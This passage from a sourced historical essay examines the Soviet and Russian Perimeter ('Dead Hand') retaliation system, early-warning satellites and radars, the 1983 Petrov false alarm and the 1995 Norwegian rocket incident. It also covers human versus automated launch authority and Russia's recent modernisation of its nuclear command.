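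Ryabikhin also passes on an unconfirmed report that Perimeter's central component uses artificial intelligence software. Borrie compares the Dead Hand to an automated telephone exchange governed by simple if-then rules, which is more plausible for a system of that age.

### Two accounts of how it decides

Researchers disagree mostly about what happens when the leaders stop answering. In Borrie's account, authority passes to officers in a protected bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) repeats the main point of this account. In Topychkanov's account, the system requests instructions from a series of people and can act alone if none of them replies.

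| | Officers in a bunker | Topychkanov's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The leadership gives authorisation in advance, during a crisis | A person alerts the system, or it alerts itself on data from its sensors |
| Signs of attack | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure readings | Data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space |
| Check on the leadership | Equipment tests whether the links to the leaders still work | The system asks for a yes or no from the General Staff, then from Cheget, then from any missile forces command centre |
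| If nobody responds | Authority to launch passes to the officers on duty | The system starts the retaliation |
| Human control | The duty officers must act before the rockets launch | Authorised commanders can see each change of status and cancel it |

In both accounts the system needs evidence of a nuclear explosion, so a cyberattack or a conventional bombing that cut the telephone lines should not be enough to start it. In the first account, silence permits a group of officers to launch, while in Topychkanov's it eventually counts as approval to launch.

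Topychkanov argues that people remain in control because they can cancel the process at any stage. But they can do so only if they can reach the machine. If its queries go unanswered because communication links are broken, the same fault may also block a cancellation.

The bunker account has more support. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists almost the same conditions: prior authorisation from the supreme commander, recorded nuclear explosions and loss of contact with him. If all of them hold, a central or reserve command post can launch with its own codes. In Podvig's account, the reserve post must also establish that the General Staff's central command post is gone. Topychkanov cites few sources for his sequence of queries, though it may still be correct.

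Even if the bunker account is right, the officers' degree of autonomy is unknown, according to Podvig. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests that they have very little. Hoffman, whom Borrie quotes, asks whether officers drilled "over and over again to follow the checklist" would do anything else once every condition on it was met. Letting the officers doubt the checklist would help them act as a safeguard but could weaken deterrence.

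Leaders who received a warning of attack could activate Perimeter and wait instead of launching at once. Perimeter would not launch if the warning was false, because no explosions would follow, but if the attack was real, retaliation would still come after the leaders' deaths. Burr and Savranskaya retell a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted assurance that it was only an exercise. Such a leader would have had reason to value a system that let him put off the decision.

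### How much protection do several conditions give?

Requiring several conditions at once looks very safe, and a simple calculation shows why. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe the real system. Suppose that, during one crisis in which the leaders have activated it, the chance that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion is 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing contact with the leadership through an ordinary fault is 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

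1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If a crew has to approve the launch and would refuse half the time, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to 1 in 200,000.

The weak point is the word "independent". The correct calculation multiplies the chance of a false reading by the chance of losing contact *given that* a false reading has occurred. A large accidental explosion near a communications centre could shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables at the same moment. Suppose that half of the events capable of fooling the sensors would also break the links. The chance of both failures is then

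1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000,

which is 50 times higher than before. With the same crew it is 1 in 4,000. Even that may be too generous to the crew, who would be looking at the same false evidence and might refuse much less often than half the time.

John Hines, who led the BDM interviews, asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off the system. Korobushin replied that it was not switched on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. This rules out most earthquakes, since most do not happen during crises. But in a conventional war, bombs might already have cut many of the links, leaving little more than the sensors and the crew to prevent a mistaken launch.

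An automatic system could also mistake an accident for an attack even if its sensors worked correctly. If one nuclear weapon detonated by accident and destroyed the leadership's communications, the sensors would accurately register both the explosion and the loss of contact. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, but a fixed rule would allow for that only if its designers had anticipated it.

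### The trigger that officers turned down

A version with no crew would have removed the last factor in the calculation. Soviet designers considered at least two ways to build one.

Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, told Hines in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger based on seismic, light and radiation sensors. It would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Hines and colleagues record that he presented it to his director, Yuri Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, and that both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the recommendation of an adviser he trusted, and Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Hines inferred that Akhromeyev was already chief of the General Staff, which would put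 the refusal after 6 September 1984.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a plan in which the supreme commander would activate Perimeter on the first signs of an attack, and the system would launch the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set period. A false alarm would do no harm as long as someone was still alive and connected to the system to send that order. The planners worried that they might be unable to stop the process once it had started, and by all indications they never deployed the system in this form.

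Podvig cites Soviet documents about another idea from the 1980s, which was to switch on an automatic mode during a period of threat and tell the adversary about it. The warning might have discouraged a strike on the leadership. The idea did not get enough support from the leaders, and according to Podvig the documents show that the system never operated in that mode.

Other interviewees contradicted Surikov. Korobushin told Hines that a system called Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, "even if every nuclear command center and all of our leaders were destroyed". Yet Surikov said Korobushin was the adviser who had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject the automatic trigger. Vitaly Kataev, a senior defence industry adviser to the party's Central Committee, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command rockets. Burr and Savranskaya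 report that several interviewees believed the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises. Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga also thought it had become operational.

Surikov's account deserves more weight than Korobushin's. Korobushin brought up Dead Hand while arguing that an American policy, which included early attacks on Soviet leaders, would have been futile, so he had a reason to make retaliation sound certain. Surikov was admitting that the military had rejected his own design. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, also supports Surikov's account. He said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". Still, both interviews survive only as summaries based on notes, and an interviewer could easily have lost the distinction between a rocket that launches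 automatically and a decision that a machine makes automatically.

The stories may also conflict less than they seem to. Engineers could have installed some of the sensors and circuits without the leadership ever switching on the automatic mode. This would reconcile Korobushin's account with the documents Podvig cites, though not with Surikov's claim that nobody built the trigger. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* says that Soviet leaders feared American missiles could kill them within minutes and invented an automatic retaliatory system in response. But the system Borrie describes, drawing on Hoffman's book, includes duty officers.

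The refusal comes closer than anything else in the Soviet period to showing whether the military distrusted machines, because cost and industrial weakness explain little of it. Moscow already had the rockets, and the institute that proposed the sensors evidently thought it could build the sensors too. The known objections were that the system might be dangerous, unreliable or impossible to stop. If Hines's date is right, Akhromeyev refused the system during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, when he would have been expected to accept it if greater fear simply led to more automation.

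But the approval came from Soviet officials too. Mozzhorin and Baklanov worked in missile research and military industry, while Akhromeyev and Korobushin were officers who would have had to work with the device. The BDM interviewees complained that the defence industry made the armed forces take weapons they had not asked for. One general said that when Dmitry Ustinov, an industrial manager, became defence minister, the military had "been taken over by the enemy". Akhromeyev may have been rejecting the device as one more product of the missile industry. A national culture of distrusting technology would not explain why the two groups disagreed.

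The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but according to Borrie, it never combined them with a system like Dead Hand because it feared an accident. The Soviet Union seems to have gone further toward automation and then stopped for a similar reason.

The United States and the Soviet Union differed more in whom they trusted with a launch than in the conditions for one. Blair writes that American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. This arrangement, known as pre-delegation, gave senior officers launch authority in advance through standing instructions, and it existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Moscow withheld the authority until a crisis and then surrounded the few people who might receive it with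 sensors, codes and automatic radio equipment. This suggests that Soviet leaders were more willing to rely on machinery than on their own commanders.

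## 1972 to 1995: early warning, false alarms and the officers who judged them

Soviet engineers found it harder to detect an attack than to send a launch order. Their first warning radars, at Olenegorsk in the Arctic and Skrunda in Latvia, entered service in August 1970, probably to alert the missile defences around Moscow. In 1972 the defence industry drew up a much larger scheme, meant to let Soviet forces launch before enemy missiles landed. The military eventually got most of the planned equipment, but many of the officers who used it learned to doubt its warnings.

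### Satellites and radars

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes a plan for two layers of sensors. The first would detect American missiles almost as soon as they took off. Satellites would pick up the heat of the missiles' exhaust, and "over-the-horizon" radars would reach American territory by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. The second layer, ordinary radars around the Soviet border, would track the warheads as they approached. The over-the-horizon radars never worked well enough to be useful, so the system came to depend on the satellites and the border radars.

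Satellites gave earlier warning, while radars measured trajectories more accurately and so gave a better idea of the size of an attack. The two systems also relied on different physics, so something that resembled a missile on a satellite's heat sensor would probably not resemble one on radar.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars might give Soviet leaders 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites might extend this to 30. To launch on warning, officers would have to assess the alarm, reach the leaders, get a decision and fire the missiles within that time. Podvig concludes that the procedures for assessment and decision must be almost automatic. But that leaves little chance to catch a mistake, so the sensors must be extraordinarily reliable.

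The extra 15 minutes were also less useful than they seem, because leaders who refused to act on satellite data alone would have to wait for the radars anyway. Podvig argues that the satellites could independently confirm an attack but not give leaders more time to decide.

Researchers disagree about whether Moscow intended to launch on warning. Petr Topychkanov, in Boulanin's volume, calls launch on warning the main principle of Soviet nuclear posture until the end of the Cold War. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, says that it was never the primary option. He points to gaps in the radar network and to the first satellites, which were deliberately designed without coverage of missiles launched from submarines. A government that planned to launch on warning would have wanted to close those gaps first. Some of them may reflect technical failure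 more than intention, since the programme's stated goal was full coverage, but Podvig's explanation fits the equipment better.

Two Soviet assumptions made the gaps tolerable. The military thought enough missiles would survive a small attack to retaliate, so the system only had to detect a large one. The military also expected a crisis to precede any nuclear war, leaving hours or days to raise the readiness of its forces. In the early 1980s Moscow began preparing to launch its missiles while an attack was still under way, which gave early warning a bigger role. According to Podvig, the procedure still relied on detecting nuclear explosions before launching Soviet missiles.

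By that time commanders had seen the system fail repeatedly. On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited a warning radar in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer processed an American missile track that operators used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the launch procedure.

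### How Oko detected launches

Podvig's history of the Oko ("eye") satellite system, which reconstructs the network from orbital data, shows that the designers planned for up to nine satellites at once and that seven were working after a series of launches in 1982. Topychkanov incorrectly writes that the system consisted of two satellites, Oko-1 and Oko-2. Forden and colleagues give nine for 1983, which matches the number of orbital slots but not the number of working satellites.

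Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor. The sensor could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so the satellite had to view the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The hot exhaust of a climbing missile would then appear just above the edge of the Earth, against the cold background of space.

This geometry determined the number of satellites. They circled the Earth twice a day on elongated orbits, at heights from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres. Each had the right view of the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so four could cover the fields around the clock if none failed. The designers allowed for nine mainly because sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, could blind a sensor. The sun was less likely to blind several satellites at once if they watched from different positions.

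The satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military had accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when no more than two working satellites were in orbit at any time. Full service began in 1982, although the software problems continued.

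A computer on the ground analysed the data and decided whether to raise an alarm. Operators could also see pictures from the satellites through a visual channel, which Ryabikhin reports the designers later removed. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written the decision algorithm and kept testing and improving it, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by his emotions. The system also set the threat level automatically, but an operator could use a separate channel to argue that a warning was wrong.

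### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre at Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five launches, and the alarm rose to "missile attack". The message went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff.

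Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They then looked at the visual channel, which did not confirm the launches. This was evidence of a false alarm but not proof, because the pictures came from the same satellite system. The border radars could not help yet, since missiles from the United States would have taken many minutes to come into range. If Petrov had waited for the radars, he would have used up the extra warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

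Petrov reported to the army's command centre that the alarm was false. Podvig lists several reasons from Petrov's account. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, and an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles. Petrov also knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost exactly aligned. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox high clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected it toward the satellite like a mirror. As the light caught one cloud after another, the computer would have counted each flash as a launch. The satellite's grazing viewing angle, which usually kept most background light out of the sensor,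 admitted a great deal of it in this case. An official Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, which is compatible with this explanation. In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which gave the operators a second viewing angle.

Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between him and the political leadership, and alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act. At most, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command, which launches nothing by itself. So the popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is probably wrong. That doesn't make his judgement any worse, since he could not have known how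 his superiors would respond to a report that the attack was real.

### How much should an officer believe an alarm?

Petrov's doubts had a sound mathematical basis. Nobody has published the real numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given day is one in a million, and the satellites detect 99 percent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

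Now imagine a billion such days. There would be 1,000 attacks, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. There would also be about a million false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, but 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than faults.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a radar is exactly as good as the satellites. Both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would raise a false alarm on the same day only about 1,000 times. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is

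980 / (980 + 1,000) ≈ 49 percent.

A shared fault would undo most of the gain, as it would with Perimeter's conditions. If the radar repeated just one in ten of the satellites' false alarms, there would be 100,000 double false alarms and the figure would drop to about 1 percent.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000.

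| Illustrative case | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | about 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors, ordinary day | about 49% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | about 1% |
| One sensor, severe crisis | about 50% |

Petrov's point about the number of missiles can be added to the same calculation. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while every false alarm looks that small. Then even in a severe crisis, the chance that a five-missile alarm is real falls from about 50 percent to about 1 percent. Petrov himself was less certain, and later put the odds at 50/50 (Macau Daily Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015).

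A computer could do this arithmetic faster than Petrov, but it lacked a good estimate of how likely an attack was and of what one would look like. Its software also did not take the political situation into account. Even a correct probability would not determine the right response. A 0.1 percent chance of nuclear attack is high enough to justify waking senior officers but far too low to justify a launch.

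### RYaN and the likelihood of an attack

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was using other means to try to estimate the likelihood of an attack. In a secret 1981 speech, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, made it the service's main objective "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The collection effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that published the speech, concludes from it and other documents that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983 under cover of NATO exercises.

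RYaN included a computer model. A 1990 review for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes its database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously weak below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45 percent.

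This was an early attempt to use software to advise the leadership on the risk of nuclear war. But the score measured relative strength, so treating it as a warning of attack meant assuming that the United States would strike once the Soviet Union became weak enough. People had chosen both the assumption and the weights, and they had hardly any past cases to check them against.

Human reporting was no better protected against error. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them. Moscow could then take these reports as evidence that its fears were justified. In a history of the war scare, the CIA (1997) judges that the fears of 1983 were exaggerated and that the superpowers were not in a confrontation likely to lead to nuclear war.

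RYaN is good evidence for Michael Horowitz's argument that states which fear a first strike turn to automation, because Andropov's speech shows that fear independently of the system itself. The Oko programme fits the argument less well, since Moscow planned it in 1972, when relations with Washington were improving.

During the same period of tension, KGB officers passed on alarming reports they doubted, whereas Petrov, at the warning centre, told his superiors that he did not believe the alarm. If he had given the political climate as much weight as it had in RYaN, he might have judged the alarm real.

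### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched there, and it rose to about 1,500 kilometres on its way toward the North Pole. The warning radar at Olenegorsk detected it and by all indications generated an alarm.

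Norway had announced the launch in advance. According to Podvig, the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. Improving the radar would not have prevented this mistake, because it had correctly detected a large rocket.

More than one Oko satellite had the American missile fields in view at the time, so officers could have seen that no mass launch was under way there. But Oko was not designed to detect missiles launched from submarines in northern waters, and the rocket might have looked like one of those.

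The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget, the briefcase terminal, to confer with military leaders during the incident. Many later accounts treat this as the only time a Russian president has activated the briefcase in an emergency. Podvig doubts that it happened. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The Russian news agency Interfax had also reported that missile defences shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in that region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

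If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he and his colleagues could at most have sent the preliminary command under the standard procedure, and there is no account of them doing so. The rocket incident is therefore weak evidence that Russia came close to launching. It shows that officers need information from outside the warning system, in this case a letter from Norway, to interpret what the system detects.

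### A culture of doubt or one man's judgement?

Research on automation bias suggests that officers could not be counted on to be as sceptical as Petrov. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse overall than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Petrov was in a harder position because he had no instrument he could fully trust.

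*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The main result combines all nine countries, so it does not show whether Russians are more sceptical of AI than others. The participants were also civilians at no risk, unlike a duty officer, who is trained for the job and answers for his mistakes.

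TIME reports that Petrov had helped to design and install the facility. He therefore knew the system unusually well, which makes it risky to treat him as a typical Soviet officer. His story has nevertheless become a standard example of human judgement, although TIME reports that he dismissed talk of heroism with "I was just doing my job." Vladimir Putin remarked on the story in 2026.

Other officers behaved much as Petrov did. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. Podvig reports that only one, at division level, obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. This is better evidence of a widespread habit of doubt than Petrov's actions, because dozens of crews faced the same message. It would also have worried anyone responsible for ensuring that the forces obeyed a real order.

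The early-warning system's designers trusted their algorithm more than they trusted operators, and by Ryabikhin's account they eventually removed the visual channel that Petrov had used to check it. Petrov believed that the investigators of the 1983 alarm had tried to make him the scapegoat for flaws in equipment that the military had rushed into service. If he was right, the military gave its officers a reason not to question a machine openly.

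So the doubt seems to have come from experience with particular equipment. Officers distrusted warnings because they had seen many false ones, and Soviet strategy allowed this because it did not require an immediate launch. American officers with equally unreliable computers might well have become just as distrustful. A better warning system could therefore make its operators less careful. If false alarms became very rare, a duty officer might never see one in his career, and he would have much less reason than Petrov to doubt the first alarm on his screen.

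## Since 1991: decay, rebuilding and the limits of what is known

The warning system that Soviet officers had learned to doubt grew much weaker after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Russia could not afford to maintain it, and several of its radars were now in other countries. Moscow has since rebuilt much of its warning and command equipment. Outsiders can follow this work fairly well because radars, satellites and tunnels are hard to hide. They know much less about how commanders would use the equipment in a war, and they still disagree about what Perimeter can do without people.

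### Years without satellites

In the 1990s the Russian defence budget fell to its lowest point while most of the warning satellites neared the end of their working lives, according to Ryabikhin. Russia and the United States nearly opened a centre in Moscow to share warning data, but never completed it.

At the end of 2014 Russia still had three Oko satellites. Ryabikhin cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that one had malfunctioned and the other two could watch for only a few hours a day. By February 2015 Podvig was reporting that Russia had lost them all, and the Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *Putin's Dead Hand* (March 2015) started from this loss. For a time Russia had only radars to warn it of an attack.

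Experts disagree about how much warning time Russia lost along with its early-warning satellites. Ryabikhin thinks satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radars do, whereas Forden, Podvig and Postol had estimated that they could add up to 15 minutes. The larger figure is more plausible for missiles fired from the United States, and it implies that losing the satellites roughly halved the time available for launch on warning. Russia let this happen, which fits Podvig's view that its planners mainly expect to absorb an attack and then retaliate, but delays in building new satellites could also explain the gap in coverage.

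By 2019 Russia had begun launching the replacement satellites, which belong to what Ryabikhin calls the Integrated Space System. The system is supposed to watch a larger area and detect missile launches more reliably. Moscow does not publish how many of the satellites are working, so outsiders infer the number from their orbits, as Podvig did for Oko, and the figure for 2026 is uncertain.

The radars recovered better. Russia retired obsolete ones and built a new type, Voronezh, on its own territory, so its early warning no longer depends on its neighbours' goodwill. Factories build much of each Voronezh in advance, and its "open architecture" should make it easier to upgrade.

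Ryabikhin writes that an operator in the rebuilt network rarely has to make a decision, but that the process cannot run without human involvement. He also considers the warning system more exposed to cyberattack than the launch network, because engineers can isolate the launch network from the internet and filter its electricity supply, while a warning system has to accept signals from outside. He compares the problem to interference from the sun, which the system's algorithm "struggled with" for some time.

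### New control systems and an old mountain

In December 2014 a National Defence Command and Control Centre took over from the General Staff command post that had directed the armed forces for fifty years. One of its three control centres manages the nuclear forces.

The Strategic Missile Forces were also installing what they call fourth-generation control systems, which arrived with the Yars missile. DefenceTalk reported that Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper Izvestia that these systems were digital and that each would have three redundant communication links. He said that command links became more important as the missiles aged. The fifth generation, planned for after 2016, was meant to send orders directly to launchers. Ryabikhin writes that it can also give modern missiles, such as Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava, their targets in flight.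 The older R-36 and UR-100 missiles cannot use this feature.

On 11 November 2020 Vladimir Putin met defence officials and industrialists in Sochi to discuss nuclear command. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) reports that he told them an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly finished. He also wanted the control systems upgraded, however advanced they already were.

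The facility was very probably Object 1335, a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, translates a poster on the history of the military unit that operates it. According to the poster, the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection date from 1975 to 1980, and construction began in 1982. The designers intended it as a backup for the missile forces' central command post. They chose the mountain partly for its "radio transparency", after surveyors had measured how well the rock conducts electricity. Radio waves pass more easily through rock that conducts poorly, so antennas could be buried deep enough to survive an attack and still transmit.

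InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Sunday Times investigation, reports that the bunker would use long-wave radio to reach mobile launchers carrying Perimeter's command rockets. According to Podvig, later versions of the rockets can transmit to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers as well as silos. Object 1335 is one of several reserve command posts, some of which are aircraft.

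Public purchasing records revealed details of the construction. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how the Danish outlet used scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to copy more than two million procurement documents. Working with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, Danwatch found that the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of cable for the site between 2018 and 2024. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the plans include at least 24 underground chambers, with main and emergency exits about 2.5 kilometres apart. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, contractors installed 5,429 light fittings and 160 ventilation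 units. Satellite pictures show large heaps of excavated rock.

### Did Moscow keep old equipment by choice?

Putin's remarks in Sochi are the clearest official statement of a preference for simple nuclear command equipment. Interfax's *Putin praises high level of control elements of Russia's strategic nuclear forces* reports that he asked for systems that are "modern, simple, and reliable like the Kalashnikov assault rifle" and based on advanced Russian technology. TWZ's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* gives a slightly different English version, in which the equipment is "regularly upgraded yet" remains simple and reliable. This wording suggests that upgrades might make the equipment less simple.

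In both translations, Putin is asking for new equipment. At the same meeting he praised command posts that receive a full picture of the situation in real time and use it to make decisions, which requires a lot of computing. "Simple" here probably means easy to operate and hard to break, much as it did for the tank designers Alexander studied. A Russian president might also use a slogan about a famous rifle when speaking to arms manufacturers, whatever their engineers were building.

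Russia's spending is better evidence. The government let old satellites deteriorate when its budget was small, and bought new radars, satellites and digital control systems once the economy recovered. Officers who preferred proven equipment would have had less reason to replace it. A lack of money therefore explains the old equipment of the 1990s better than a preference for proven equipment does.

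Designers did develop the command rockets in small steps, moving the same idea onto a newer missile each time. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) lists four versions. The first used a silo-based missile. Then came Gorn on the mobile Pioneer missile and Sirena on the Topol, and Sirena-M, based on the Yars, was due by 2025. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled businessman and an opponent of Putin, but his list mostly concerns hardware. The pattern fits the design method Alexander described. That method did not prevent the Soviet Union and Russia from keeping an automated system in service for four decades and modernising it repeatedly.

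The supply of parts was a separate constraint. Danwatch found that several Western companies had been key to modernising Russian nuclear bases. Putin's request for domestic technology may therefore reflect fear of sanctions and sabotage more than any view about complexity.

Horowitz's argument that fear of a first strike drives automation is hard to test on these years. Relations with the West worsened at roughly the same time as Russia became able to pay for new equipment, so either fear or money could explain the rebuilding. The bunker offers a little evidence for separating the two. Podvig concludes from the poster that Object 1335 never stopped operating. If he is right, Moscow kept up its means of retaliating after an attack even while its satellites failed one by one, so it seems to have put survivable command ahead of early warning when it had to choose.

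### Did anyone ever switch Perimeter off?

Danwatch presents the work at Kosvinsky Kamen as the "reactivation" of a doomsday system, and writes that analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant. 311 Institute, a futurist consultancy, writes that until recently people thought Russia had deactivated Perimeter in about 1995, but it names nobody who gave or received an order to deactivate it.

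Podvig rejects the idea, telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated." He thinks the modernisation probably gave the bunker more capacity without changing its purpose. He also sees no sign of paranoia in it, since any nuclear force needs a command system that can survive an attack.

Part of the disagreement is about what "Perimeter" refers to. Podvig uses the name for one communication channel among many, consisting mainly of the command rockets. He treats "Dead Hand" as a loose label for the whole arrangement by which reserve command posts can order retaliation if the leaders are gone. According to the 2001 book he edited, the rockets entered service but launch only on orders from people at a central or reserve command post. Colonel Valery Yarynich used "Perimeter" for a larger system that included the bunker's crew and its sensors. According to a passage from his 2003 book, quoted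 by a reader below Ryabikhin's essay, the system returned to its initial state if no explosions occurred within a certain time. Yarynich wrote that it had "no capability for preparing a launch order automatically" without the crew.

Podvig and Yarynich are often quoted against each other, but they agree on the most important point, that people in a bunker give the last order.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general, has complicated this. He helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component for it, according to Khodorkovsky. In 2022 he wrote that specialists were preparing the Perimeter automation system at Object 1335 for experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that the system was technically capable of carrying out an automatic retaliatory strike.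 He used the Russian words for both "automated" and "automatic", so the distinction was evidently deliberate. The leadership would still have to switch the system into automatic mode beforehand.

If Yarynich was right about the Soviet system and Khalin is right about the current one, Russia has added the capability that Marshal Akhromeyev reportedly refused in the 1980s. Podvig disagrees, writing that the capability already existed then. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence that nobody deactivated the bunker. It includes a 1985 memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for automatic operation was getting too little attention, but this does not show that engineers had installed the equipment.

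Podvig also thinks it makes little difference at this stage whether a person or a machine acts. If an officer deep in a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, a wire could do the same job. He worries more about the earlier steps, when people assess a warning and decide whether to send the preliminary command, because everything afterwards follows from them. A mistake there would matter most if the leaders sent the preliminary command early in a crisis, as they probably would in the automatic mode.

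Podvig's argument assumes that the officer would follow the procedure without exercising judgment. Yet Podvig also mentions the missile divisions that received a mistaken preliminary command and, with one exception, ignored it. An officer in the bunker might likewise notice that a single explosion did not look like an attack, though he would have much less information than those divisions had and perhaps nobody left to ask. The automatic mode would remove a safeguard of uncertain value when no other human safeguard remained.

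### What each witness could know

Officials have spoken about Perimeter a few times. Karakayev confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was on combat duty. Life.ru's *Автоматика Судного дня* (2026) reports that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in 2018 that it worked effectively. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump.

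| Claim | Could the speaker know? | What the speaker gains | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarynich, 2003: a crew must act | Yes, for the Soviet system he worked on | Credit for having opposed full automation | Design documents, other officers |
| Perimeter frozen about 1995 | No named witness | A better story about its return | An order, or a gap in unit records |
| Karakayev, 2011: it is on duty | Yes, as commander | Deterrence | Unit records, rocket tests |
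| Medvedev, 2025: an allusion | Probably that it exists | Intimidation | Nothing, as he gave no details |
| Khalin, 2026: it can work automatically | Yes, for equipment he developed | Pride in his own work | Technical documents, a second developer |
| Danwatch and partners, 2026: "reactivated" | Yes for the building, no for the software | Attention | Satellite images, for the building only |

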